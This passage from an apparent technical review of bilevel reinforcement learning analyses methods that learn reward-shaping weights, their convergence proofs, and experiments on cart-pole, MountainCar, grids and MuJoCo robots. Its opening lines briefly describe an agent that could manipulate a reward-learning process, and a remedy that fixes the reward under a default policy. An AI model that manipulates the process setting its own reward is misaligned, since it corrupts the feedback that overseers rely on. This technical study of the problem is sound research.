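Their remedy is to use the reward that the process would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the career example, this could mean always using the mother's answer, whether or not the agent asks her. A designer using a two-level method could approximate this by collecting feedback on a default policy and fixing the primary reward before training. The agent then could not manipulate the reward, but the feedback could still be wrong.

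For errors of that kind, reward-robust reinforcement learning maximises the worst-case return over a set of plausible rewards. Liu, Summa and colleagues build on earlier results showing that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to this for a particular set of reward errors. An entropy bonus in the inner level could therefore protect the policy against some errors in the blended reward, but the outer level would still select weights using the original primary reward.

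A robust outer level would instead score each trained policy by its worst return over several candidate primary rewards. In HalfCheetah, one candidate could include a penalty for using the joints and another could leave it out. Weights that made the robot run faster would then no longer improve the score if the added joint penalty outweighed the gain in speed. This would protect only against errors the designer had thought to include among the candidates.

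## Convergence proofs for two-level reinforcement learning

Even if good weights exist, an algorithm may not find them. A convergence theorem bounds how close an algorithm comes to a solution for a given amount of work. In two-level reinforcement learning, the solution is usually a stationary point, where the outer gradient is zero, and none of the theorems below guarantees the best possible weights. Accuracy ε means that the expected squared length of the outer gradient is at most ε. If the work is of order ε⁻³, making ε ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as much work. Some papers measure work in outer updates, and others in samples from the environment.

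### Why standard proofs fail

Most bilevel theory assumes that the inner problem has a single, bowl-shaped optimum. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, explain that the expected return is not concave in the policy parameters, so the implicit gradient may not be defined. Many proofs therefore use a weaker requirement, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For some fixed μ > 0, every policy must satisfy

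‖∇R(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ (R_best − R(θ))

where R is the return that the inner level maximises. Gradient ascent then cannot stall below the best return.

Even a choice between two actions violates this condition. Suppose A earns 1, B earns nothing, and the policy chooses A with probability p = sigmoid(θ). The gradient is p(1 − p) and the shortfall is 1 − p, so the squared gradient divided by the shortfall is p²(1 − p). This ratio is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.01, and it approaches zero as p does, so no fixed μ satisfies the condition. With a more flexible policy, gradient ascent can stall completely. If p = sigmoid(θ³ − 3θ), ascent from a very negative θ stops at θ = −1, where p is 0.88, although a large positive θ would bring p close to 1.

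The data also depend on the policy, so changing a reward weight changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, whereas the validation examples stay the same when a programmer tunes a classifier. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the resulting difference between the episodes of a partly trained policy and those of the optimal one. The bound is proportional to episode length, so the same training error can matter more in long tasks.

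### Implicit gradients with exact derivatives

PARL is mainly a method for learning rewards from human preferences, but its outer level can use any score of the trained policy's episodes, including the primary return. Its algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy-gradient steps on the current reward and then updates the reward parameters once with the implicit gradient, as BARFI does. After T rounds, the average squared outer gradient is of order 1/T.

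This rate is measured in rounds, and the proof assumes exact derivatives at both levels. The form of the bound suggests that each round takes one more policy step than the last, which would mean about 500,000 steps in 1,000 rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover BARFI as Gupta and colleagues ran it, with 15 updates per round, stored episodes and a truncated inverse.

Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that the inner problem satisfies the PL condition, has a unique optimum, and has a Hessian whose eigenvalues all stay away from zero. They argue that common types of policy satisfy the PL condition. Zeng and colleagues disagree, and the calculation above supports them. The Hessian assumption also fails in the two-action example, because with a misleading bonus of 2z for B, the second derivative of the inner objective is (1 − 2z)p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5.

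An L2 penalty can fix the example. At z = 1, the return's curvature never exceeds about 0.1, so the penalty coefficient of 0.5 used earlier makes the inner objective concave everywhere. But a neural network may need a much stronger penalty, which would distort the policy more.

### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives by adjusting the weights and a policy together. They list the reward-shaping problem of Hu and colleagues among their applications. With R_φ for the weighted return, their value-penalty method solves

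maximise over φ and θ: J(θ) − (1/w) [ max over θ′ of R_φ(θ′) − R_φ(θ) ]

The bracket is the policy's shortfall from the best weighted return. A small w penalises this shortfall heavily. Keeping the shortfall below δ requires w to be at most proportional to δ.

In each round, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm first finds a nearly optimal policy for the current weighted reward. The method then compares this policy with the one it is adjusting and takes one gradient step on both φ and θ. For a single global weight, the step lowers z in proportion to the extra auxiliary reward that the nearly optimal policy collects.

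The number of rounds is of order 1/(wε), up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter limit on the shortfall requires more rounds. An alternative, the Bellman penalty, compares the policy's action probabilities with the optimal action values in each state. With this penalty, w needs to shrink only as √δ, but the inner problem must be regularised.

Shen's group proved that a global optimum of the penalised problem nearly solves the original one. They proved the same for local optima when the policy is a table of action probabilities. However, their convergence theorem guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small.

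In the two-action example, the result can depend on the starting policy. Suppose w = 0.1, z starts at 1, there is no regularisation, and the agent adjusts p directly. The best policy for the weighted reward always chooses B and earns an auxiliary return of 2, while the adjustable policy earns 2(1 − p). The method therefore lowers z while p is above zero. Meanwhile, the penalty lowers p until z drops below 0.55.

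With small steps from p = 0.5, p falls to about 0.22 before z passes 0.55, after which the policy recovers and always chooses A. From p = 0.4, p reaches zero while z is still 0.76, and both stop changing. The method has converged to a stationary point where the agent always chooses the wrong action.

### An actor-critic method for reward shaping

Nested training is expensive, so Zeng and colleagues update everything in one loop. Their reward-shaping formulation is

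Inner: π_φ = argmax over π of E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_p(s_t, a_t) + r̂_φ(s_t, a_t) ) ]

Outer: maximise J(π_φ) over φ

Here r̂_φ is any auxiliary reward with adjustable parameters. Setting it to z_φ(s, a) r_aux(s, a) gives the problem of learning state-dependent weights.

The algorithm keeps two policies. The response policy trains on the weighted reward. The nudged policy trains on the same reward but counts the primary reward slightly more, by a factor of 1 + w. Both receive an entropy bonus. Applied to reward weights, one iteration goes as follows:

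1. The response policy takes one action, a, in state s. Before each step, its episode restarts with probability 1 − γ, so that states appear with their discounted frequencies.
2. The nudged policy does the same in a separate copy of the environment, taking action a′ in state s′.
3. The algorithm adds (ζ/w) [ r_aux(s′, a′) ∇_φ z_φ(s′, a′) − r_aux(s, a) ∇_φ z_φ(s, a) ] to φ, where ζ is the outer step size.
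4. Both policies take a policy-gradient step on the weighted reward and the entropy bonus. The nudged policy also follows w times the gradient of the primary return.
5. The algorithm moves each policy's estimate of the value of the state it just left towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state.
6. The step sizes, w and the strength of the entropy bonus shrink slightly.

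Step 3 lowers a global weight if the agent collects less auxiliary reward when the primary reward is weighted more heavily. This works because, at the optimum of the regularised inner problem, a small increase in the primary reward's weight changes the auxiliary return at the same rate as a small increase in the auxiliary weight changes the primary return. The algorithm can therefore measure the first rate to obtain the second, without computing a Hessian.

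In the two-action example with an entropy bonus of strength 0.5 and z = 1, the response policy chooses A with probability 0.119. With w = 0.1, the nudged policy chooses A with probability 0.142, which lowers the auxiliary return by 0.045. Dividing this change by w gives an estimated outer gradient of −0.45, close to the exact −0.42. With w = 0.01, the estimate is −0.423.

This accuracy comes with more noise, because the algorithm divides the difference between two randomly sampled rewards by w. In the example, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 at w = 0.1 and 92 at w = 0.01.

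With a fixed entropy bonus, the method needs on the order of ε⁻³ samples to reach a stationary point of the regularised problem. If the bonus shrinks to zero, reaching a stationary point of the original problem takes on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ samples, so making ε ten times smaller could require ten billion times as many. The bonus shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/20) after k iterations, so halving it from its initial value takes about a million iterations. Both bounds apply to the best set of weights found during training, which need not be the last.

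The assumptions raise more serious doubts. The theorems cover policies that store a score for every state-action pair and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. They assume that the Hessian is always invertible. But adding the same constant to every score in a state doesn't change the policy, so the return is flat in that direction and the Hessian is never invertible. Fixing one score per state would remove this redundancy, but the two-action example would still have zero curvature at p = 0.5.

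Requiring an invertible Hessian near the optimal policy may be enough with a fixed entropy bonus, but it cannot work in general once the bonus vanishes. At z = 0.5 in the two-action example, the slope of the regularised primary return is −5 for a bonus strength of 0.1 and −50 for 0.01, and the return jumps as the bonus strength goes to zero. The proof requires the gradient to exist everywhere, so it excludes the situation where a misspecified reward switches the optimal policy.

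The proof also assumes that the outer level can estimate its gradient from independent samples of a fixed distribution, but in reward shaping the samples come from episodes of a changing policy. The paper's appendix on reward shaping gives the formulation but no estimator that would meet this assumption.

### Fewer samples and neural-network policies

*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proved the first sample bound for continuous states and actions. The bound is also of order ε⁻³ and relies on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Later work improved the bound to order ε⁻² in two ways.

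One approach uses the known form of the optimal policy when the inner problem includes an entropy bonus. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, start from the fact that this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ is the strength of the bonus and Q the action value in the weighted reward. Differentiating the logarithm gives

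∇_φ log π(s, a) = ( W(s, a) − U(s) ) / λ

W(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of r_aux ∇_φ z_φ after action a in state s, and U(s) is the average of W(s, a) over the policy's actions. The agent can learn both like ordinary value functions, using r_aux ∇_φ z_φ as the reward.

For one global weight, W − U is how much more auxiliary reward an action brings than the policy's average. Substituting the formula into the BiPaRS gradient theorem gives a gradient that lowers the weight if the actions that bring more auxiliary reward tend to bring less primary reward. In the two-action example, the gradient is exactly −0.42.

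The formula holds exactly only if the policy can represent the optimal action probabilities. Saxena and colleagues also allow policies that can't, including neural networks, but the outer gradient then contains an error that more samples don't remove. Their outer objective uses preferences between episodes, so applying the method to reward weights means replacing that objective with the primary return.

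*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) instead reduces the noise from comparing two nearby policies. It evaluates both policies on the same episodes and reweights the data to account for their different action probabilities. Most of the noise then cancels before the division by w. In the two-action example with w = 0.01, applying this idea to a single sampled action reduces the standard deviation from 92 to about 0.16.

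Their theorem covers a specific type of multilayer network, with continuous states and a finite set of actions. It also replaces the global PL condition, which they show by counterexample can fail with smooth policies. A strong penalty on departing from a reference policy makes the inner objective well behaved near that policy, and the proof shows that training stays in that region with high probability. The agent must therefore stay close to the reference policy, which limits how much it can learn from a new reward. The action-value estimator also needs fixed features that can represent the exact values for all the policies and rewards considered. In a small continuous-state test, the squared gradient fell at roughly the predicted rate.

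All these methods treat φ as a general list of reward parameters, so they allow state-dependent weights if the reward is bounded and changes smoothly with φ. Applying a sigmoid to each weight, for example, keeps it bounded.

| Result | Stationary point of | Neural-network policies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | The original problem, if its optimum is unique | Only if the PL and Hessian conditions hold | ε⁻¹ rounds |
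| Shen and colleagues | The penalised problem | No | 1/(wε) rounds |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | The regularised problem | Only if the PL condition holds | ε⁻³ samples |
| Zeng and colleagues | The regularised or the original problem | No | ε⁻³ or ε⁻¹⁰ samples |
| Saxena and colleagues | The regularised problem | Yes, with a possible remaining error | ε⁻² samples |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | The regularised problem near a reference policy | Yes, for a specific architecture | ε⁻² samples |

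*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on general bilevel theory, allows many inner optima and proves, under a local PL condition, that the outer gradient exists if exactly one of them is best for the outer level. Its method samples several inner solutions and keeps the one with the best outer score. In reward design, this choice would overrate the blank reward described earlier.

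The method in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) requires only the solution that the inner level returns. It changes one outer parameter at a time and measures how the solution changes. This would suit a training program that cannot be differentiated, but a table of 400 weights would require training 401 policies per round.

### Stationary points and misspecified rewards

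At a stationary point, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the primary return, even after the policy has adapted. The agent may still perform the task badly, and the auxiliary reward may still be harmful.

In tasks with finitely many states and actions, almost every set of weights is a stationary point of the original problem because, as with the centre bonus, the primary return changes only at thresholds where a different policy becomes optimal. Stationarity is therefore almost meaningless in the original problem. The initial weights usually satisfy the ε⁻¹⁰ guarantee before training starts, and any improvement on them depends on the slope that the entropy bonus provides during training.

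A fixed entropy bonus makes stationarity more informative, but the gradient can still be small at both good and bad weights. In the two-action example with a bonus strength of 0.1, the slope is equally small at z = 0, where the agent almost always chooses the correct action, and at z = 1, where it almost never does. Both weights satisfy the stationarity condition at ε = 10⁻⁶. Ruling out the harmful one requires a slightly smaller ε, at which a sample complexity of ε⁻² means more than a trillion samples, before counting constant factors.

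The starting weights therefore matter. If the outer level starts with every auxiliary weight at zero and takes small enough steps along the exact gradient, the primary return cannot fall below what the agent would get without the auxiliary reward. BiPaRS and BARFI start from naive shaping, which gives them a signal on some sparse tasks but removes this protection. A designer can recover much of the protection by also training an agent on the primary reward alone and keeping whichever policy has the higher primary return.

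## Experiments with deliberately good, bad and mixed auxiliary rewards

Bahrpeyma reviewed methods that change a shaping reward during training and found none that both chooses the reward by measured performance and guarantees that the task's optimal policies stay optimal. BiPaRS and BARFI lack this guarantee, so the evidence for them is mostly experimental. The experiments are easiest to interpret when the tasks are small and the experimenters already know whether each auxiliary reward is good or bad.

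### Helpful, harmful and random rewards in cart-pole

Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on cart-pole, where an agent pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves its track or 200 steps have passed. The primary reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses the force of each push in one version of the task and has only two actions in the other.

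All the methods used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each method had 20 runs of 1.2 million training steps. The score is the average episode length in steps, with a maximum of 200. Every weight started at 1.

The helpful reward gives the agent 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. With two actions, PPO alone levelled off at 170, while all the methods that used the helpful reward, including naive shaping, came close to 200. When the agent could choose the force, the difference was small, and the average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with the incremental variant. Because naive shaping also did well without learning the weights, this test mainly shows that learning them does no harm when the auxiliary reward is good.

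The harmful reward subtracts 0.1 whenever the agent reduces the pole's lean. At full weight, an agent that corrects the lean on all 200 steps loses about 18 in discounted auxiliary reward, whereas the penalty for letting the pole fall is at most 1. Constant correction is worthwhile only when the weight is below about 0.06. As expected, naive shaping did badly throughout training.

| Auxiliary reward and method | Agent chooses the force | Two actions |
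|---|---|---|
| None, PPO alone | about 180 | 170 |
| Helpful, all shaping methods | slightly better than PPO alone | almost 200 |
| Harmful, naive shaping | low | low |
| Harmful, BiPaRS with explicit mapping | 130 | – |
| Harmful, BiPaRS with either meta-gradient method | about 180 | above 170 |
| Random, best BiPaRS result | about 170 | 150 |

BiPaRS recovered from the harmful reward by giving it negative weights. A weight of −1 turns the penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1, which in effect restores the helpful reward. This explains how the two meta-gradient methods could beat PPO alone in the two-action version. For this reason, one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues found the word "harmful" slightly misleading, since the reward contains a useful signal and only needs inverting.

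Another reviewer noticed that the plotted weights went down to −100. At that weight, each correction gives a reward of 10, ten times the penalty for dropping the pole, so the agent was learning almost entirely from the inverted auxiliary reward.

The experimenters also used their knowledge of the rewards to choose settings. Hu and colleagues made the learning rate of the weight function 50 times higher for the harmful and random rewards than for the helpful one, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. At the lower rate, the average weights moved by only 0.5 and 0.8 during the entire helpful test. At that pace, the weights on the harmful reward would probably still have been above 0.06 when training ended. A designer who doesn't know whether a reward is helpful has to pick one rate for both cases, but these two tests used different rates.

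In a follow-up test, the agent trained a new policy from scratch, with the weights it had learned from the harmful reward held fixed. It learned much faster than before and ended with a better policy than PPO alone. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore seems to come from the time the weights needed to change sign. The result shows that the learned weights are useful. Hu and colleagues also take it as proof that the weights are correct, but very different weights could have been just as useful.

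The random rewards lay between −1 and 1, so many were far larger than the rewards of 0.1 in the other tests. BiPaRS did better than the other shaping methods but worse than PPO with no auxiliary reward, so setting every weight to zero would have been better than using the weights it learned. Hu and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can get stuck when similar states and actions have opposite rewards. A smooth weight function gives similar states and actions similar weights, so correcting the reward for one makes the reward for the other worse.

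### One weight or many

The helpful and harmful rewards are good or bad in every state, so a single weight is enough to correct them. The reviewer who objected to the word "harmful" also pointed this out, and asked Hu and colleagues to compare BiPaRS with a single learned weight. They did so for the version of the task in which the agent chooses the force. With either reward, the agent learned faster and reached better results using the single weight than using any state-dependent version of BiPaRS.

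This is unsurprising, because every sample helps to estimate the one number, while the weight network has more than 200 parameters to fit. Hu and colleagues also report that the network's weights differed only slightly between states in these two tests, so it had slowly learned something close to a single weight.

The reviewer proposed a third test in which a single weight should fail. The auxiliary reward is +0.1 for correcting a lean to the right and −0.1 for correcting a lean to the left. Any nonzero global weight therefore penalises one of the two corrections, so the safest one is close to zero, which amounts to training on the primary reward alone. The BiPaRS methods did best, and the single weight did not match its earlier performance.

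Hu and colleagues also plotted the weights that explicit mapping learned for 100 states with different cart positions and pole angles but the same velocities. The weights varied considerably with both position and angle. However, the sign of the auxiliary reward depends only on the direction of the lean, so correcting it only requires weights to vary with the angle. The variation with position might reflect something useful, such as the need to keep the cart on its track, or it might be noise. The plot shows that the weights depend on the state, but not whether they do so in the right way.

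These results suggest starting with a single weight and moving to state-dependent weights only if the auxiliary reward is likely to be good in some states and bad in others.

### Good and reversed advice in CartPole and MountainCar

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests with BARFI. Their version of CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The auxiliary reward is based on a controller, a simple formula they tuned by hand until it solved the task. The well-aligned reward is +5 when the agent's action matches the controller's and −1 when it doesn't, and the misaligned reward is the opposite.

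In MountainCar, the car receives a reward of 1 for reaching the hilltop and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the fraction of episodes that succeed. One auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step in which the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is a good way to gain energy. The other is the car's speed, which is only partly related to success.

| Method | CartPole, well-aligned | CartPole, misaligned | MountainCar, push with the motion | MountainCar, speed |
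|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.90 ± 0.1 |
| Naive shaping | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.63 ± 0.1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 8.98 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

Gupta and colleagues do not define the ± figures or say how many runs they averaged here, although their related learning curves for the two tasks average 20 runs.

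The largest difference between BARFI and naive shaping is in CartPole with the misaligned reward. Under naive shaping, an agent that follows the controller receives 1 − 5 = −4 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the pole up for 500 steps gives a discounted return of about −397. An agent that does the opposite of what the controller recommends receives 2 per step, for a discounted return of about 17 before the pole falls on the ninth step. Naive shaping therefore rewards the agent for dropping the pole quickly.

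Following the controller becomes the better of these two policies once the weight falls below about 0.18. One global weight could therefore have fixed the problem, as in the cart-pole test with the harmful reward. Gupta and colleagues did not compare BARFI with learning one global weight, so it isn't clear that BARFI's more flexible reward was an advantage here. BARFI scored slightly below naive shaping with the well-aligned reward, which is a small loss given the protection it offers against a misaligned one.

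The speed reward is a more realistic test because it is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The car needs speed to climb the hill, but reaching the top ends the episode, so the car stops earning the speed reward. BARFI succeeded in 90% of episodes and naive shaping in 63%. This is a useful improvement, but it is much smaller than in CartPole, and the margins of 0.1 make it less certain.

The reward for pushing with the motion is also misspecified by the formal definition. A car that always pushes with its motion and reaches the top in 120 steps collects about 70 in discounted bonuses, but one that stays in the valley forever by braking on one step in ten collects about 90. Naive shaping still succeeded 99% of the time, presumably because the agent reached the hilltop long before it could discover this strategy.

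The table has no row for training on the primary reward alone. That might have worked well in CartPole, where the agent receives primary reward at every step. The scores therefore show that BARFI can withstand a bad auxiliary reward, but not how much it gains from a good one.

### Why potential-based shaping failed with the good advice

Potential-based shaping scored 8.98 in CartPole with the good advice and a perfect 500 with the bad advice. This does not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which covers potentials that depend only on the state. The CartPole advice also depends on the action, and Gupta and colleagues extended the formula to

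F = γ r_aux(s′, a′) − r_aux(s, a)

They point out that an agent that always takes the recommended action receives 5γ − 5 per step, which is negative and may discourage it. But with γ = 0.99 this is only −0.05, compared with +1 for keeping the pole up, so it can hardly explain the failure by itself.

The telescoping sum gives a better explanation. From any step onwards, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −r_aux(s, a), which, unlike −Φ(s), depends on the action taken at that step. With the good advice, this sum is −5 for the recommended action and +1 for the other, so shaping favours the wrong action by 6. One wrong push usually reduces the task reward by less than that, because the agent can correct it with the next push.

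Reversing the advice reverses this effect, so the shaping reward favours the correct action by 6. This also fits the two failures in the table, where the agent with potential-based shaping and good advice lasted 8.98 steps and the one with naive shaping and bad advice lasted 9.04, as one would expect if both agents had learned to do the opposite of what the controller recommended.

Gupta and colleagues write that there is no prescribed way to design potentials for rewards that depend on actions, but Hu and colleagues list the same formula as an existing method for giving advice on actions. Adding r_aux(s, a) back when the agent compares actions cancels the bias and makes the method sound, but the direct extension omits this step.

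The same bias explains the zero in MountainCar with the reward for pushing with the motion. Potential-based shaping favours the other actions by 1, as much as reaching the hilltop is worth. The explanation differs for the speed reward, because speed is part of the state and the theorem applies. Shaping then does not change the average policy update, so if the car never reaches the hilltop, the shaping reward adds noise but, on average, no guidance.

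Bahrpeyma cites this work as showing that a shaping method can preserve the optimal policies and still harm learning. The CartPole result is poor evidence for that, because the shaping reward there wasn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. The speed result is more relevant, but without a score for the primary reward alone, it shows only that shaping didn't help enough.

### Weight maps in the grid

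Gupta and colleagues used 40 runs for their grid tests. Naive shaping with the centre bonus left the agent looping, but BARFI learned to disregard the bonus and solve the task. The map of learned weights shows that BARFI turned the centre bonus into a penalty. A global weight would have had the same effect here.

The partly wrong grid is a better test of state-dependent weights because no global weight suits both of its regions. The auxiliary reward is the agent's distance from the goal in moves when the agent is near the start, and minus that distance when it is near the goal. BARFI learned weights that negated the misleading reward near the start, and it kept using the reward near the goal.

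For the partly wrong grid, Gupta and colleagues plotted an "effective reward" that adds the weighted auxiliary reward to the unweighted primary reward but leaves out BARFI's free reward term, so the plot doesn't show the full reward that the agent received. The maps need careful reading because a negative weight in one region could partly cancel a positive free term there. The ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, cover the optimisation settings but not the free term.

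The errors in this grid are also easy for BARFI's reward function to correct. Each of its three terms is a weighted sum of 16 smooth, wave-shaped functions of the agent's position, so each term can change sign between one half of the grid and the other. The function would have more trouble with errors scattered over individual squares, much as BiPaRS had trouble with random rewards.

### Missing comparisons

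Only the mixed cart-pole test and the partly wrong grid use auxiliary rewards that are deliberately right in some states and wrong in others. Of these, only the cart-pole test compares state-dependent weights with a single learned weight. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked for that comparison thought the method by Hu and colleagues would be most valuable for improving rewards that are roughly right, and suggested rewarding a simulated humanoid for the height of its head. Such a test would be closer to how designers work, since they rarely write a reward that is wrong everywhere.

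The same reviewer asked for a comparison with learning a reward from scratch, in which the auxiliary reward is 1 everywhere and the weights start at zero. The published experiments don't include this comparison, so one cannot tell how much BiPaRS benefits from the designer's knowledge and how much from its freedom to reshape the reward.

One of the baselines that Hu and colleagues compared with BiPaRS was also flawed. Dynamic potential-based advice converts any auxiliary reward into a potential, supposedly without changing the optimal policies. According to Bahrpeyma, Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 and 2022 that the method can change them, and that correcting the error removes much of its benefit. Its poor performance with the harmful reward is therefore weak evidence about how correct forms of potential-based shaping would perform.

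Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping as an alternative. It leaves the reward unchanged, uses the advice only when choosing actions, and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under its stated conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading. This would be a strong baseline for both methods because it protects against bad advice without an outer level. But it phases out good and bad advice on the same schedule, whereas learned weights can keep the good parts.

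### Independent tests and later use

All these results come from the methods' developers. Independent replications are hard to find, as are later papers that use BiPaRS or BARFI as a baseline on small tasks. The *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) restates the original BiPaRS results and calls for more research on the method's performance and applicability.

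*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) compares BiPaRS conceptually with its own method, ROSA. ROSA treats shaping as a game in which one player builds the shaping reward from scratch and the other learns the task. The paper describes bilevel methods such as BiPaRS as the closest earlier work, but argues that BiPaRS needs a useful shaping reward to begin with.

The cart-pole tests support a narrower version of this objection, that BiPaRS needs an informative auxiliary reward, even if that reward points in the wrong direction at first. BiPaRS coped with the harmful reward because that reward contained the same information as the helpful one with the sign reversed. Random rewards contained no information about the task, and with them BiPaRS did worse than PPO alone.

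## Comparison with hand-tuned weights and reward search

Most designers set reward weights by hand. They guess values, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the values and train again. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent". A method that learns the weights should at least beat this routine, and also simpler ways of automating it.

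### How designers choose weights

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from eight research groups of how they designed rewards for the driving agents they had trained. All eight wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers that the study examined most closely fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step.

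In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth et al. (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Their experiments confirmed that a reward can overfit to the learning algorithm and settings the designer happened to use, and work less well with others. They also observed that most experts judged each state-action pair separately, by how good it seemed relative to the others. The agent maximises the sum of rewards, so this habit leads to faulty task descriptions. The centre bonus in the grid is an example, since rewards of 50 for the centre and 100 for the goal look sensible one step at a time.

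A two-level method avoids that second mistake because its outer level scores whole episodes. It doesn't prevent overfitting to the learner, and may even encourage it, since the outer level chooses weights for one learner. Neither BiPaRS nor BARFI has a published test in which a different algorithm trains on the learned weights.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how hard hand-tuning is. They asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Each participant watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After every change to the weights, five participants saw each clip's return under the new reward. The other six also saw an alignment score, between −1 and 1, for how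 well the reward's ranking of the clips agreed with the expert's.

The group without the score changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of episodes. The group with the score made 44 changes on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63%. The standard error of the 20% success rate is also 20 percentage points, which is what five participants would produce if one person's reward worked every time and the other four people's rewards never did. Tuning by hand therefore seems to have produced rewards that worked either almost always or almost never.

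None of these participants trained an agent between changes, because training would have taken too long for an interactive study. Outside the study, each of the 50 changes could require a training run.

### Robots with a low-torque reward

Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The agent sets the torque at every joint, and the primary reward is the standard one for each robot, which mainly pays for moving forward. The auxiliary reward favours gentle movement:

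r_aux(s, a) = w (0.25 − average absolute torque)

The scale w is 16 in Hopper, a one-legged robot whose torques range from −1 to 1. The auxiliary reward is therefore +4 per step at zero torque and −12 at full torque. The standard task reward is 1 per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second. Raising the average torque by 0.25 lowers the auxiliary reward by 4 per step, so the robot would have to hop 4 metres per second faster to make up for it. Naive shaping therefore gives the agent an incentive to barely move.

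Each method used PPO and had 10 runs of 3.2 million training steps, or 4.8 million in Walker2d. In Hopper, both meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS earned far more primary reward than the baselines. The explicit-mapping version came slightly behind them but still beat all the baselines. With the meta-gradient versions, the agent first used less torque, as the auxiliary reward encouraged, and later used more. BiPaRS also raised the torque in Walker2d, but in Swimmer and HalfCheetah it only slowed the decline in torque.

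The baselines were naive shaping, dynamic potential-based advice and RCPO (reward constrained policy optimisation), but not PPO on the primary reward alone, which amounts to a fixed weight of zero. A designer would try that weight first, because the low-torque reward conflicts with the task. Without this baseline, one cannot tell whether BiPaRS gained anything from the auxiliary reward or only learned to ignore it. Hu and colleagues describe the aim of the test as showing the disadvantage of fully exploiting the given reward.

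RCPO is an odd opponent because it solves a different problem. It looks for the highest primary return among policies that respect a limit, here an average torque of 0.25. It subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average torque − 0.25))

If the robot uses an average torque of 0.4, RCPO keeps raising λ until the torque falls. BiPaRS also adjusts a weight on torque during training, but it lowers the weight when saving torque reduces the primary return. When good hopping requires more torque than the 0.25 limit, RCPO should score lower than BiPaRS because it enforces that limit.

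Some hand-tuning also remained. Hu and colleagues chose w separately for each robot, from 10 in Walker2d to 100 in HalfCheetah, so that the two rewards were similar in size early in training. They restricted the learned weights to between −1 and 1 and started them at the maximum, so w set the limit on the auxiliary reward's influence.

### HalfCheetah with a quadrupled control cost

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on HalfCheetah, with forward movement as the primary reward and the control cost −c‖a‖² as the auxiliary reward, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques. They ran 15 trials with the standard value of c and 15 with four times that value. With the standard cost, REINFORCE, an actor-critic method and both versions of BARFI all learned to run. With the quadrupled cost, only the two versions of BARFI made progress.

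The standard value of c is 0.1 and the robot has six joints, so the penalty for full torque is 0.6 per step in the first test and 2.4 in the second. Early in training, the robot incurs this penalty without gaining much speed. The baselines probably learned to stand nearly still, as the hopper would have under naive shaping.

BARFI learned a single global weight here, φ_3, and a constant free term, φ_1. Only φ_3 can affect how policies rank, because HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps and φ_1 adds the same total to each. The experiment therefore supports learning the strength of a penalty but does not test state-dependent weights.

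In the second test, a weight of 0.25 on the quadrupled cost gives exactly the standard cost, with which the baselines learned well. A simple search over the weights 0, 0.25 and 1 would therefore have solved this test.

### Were the comparisons fair?

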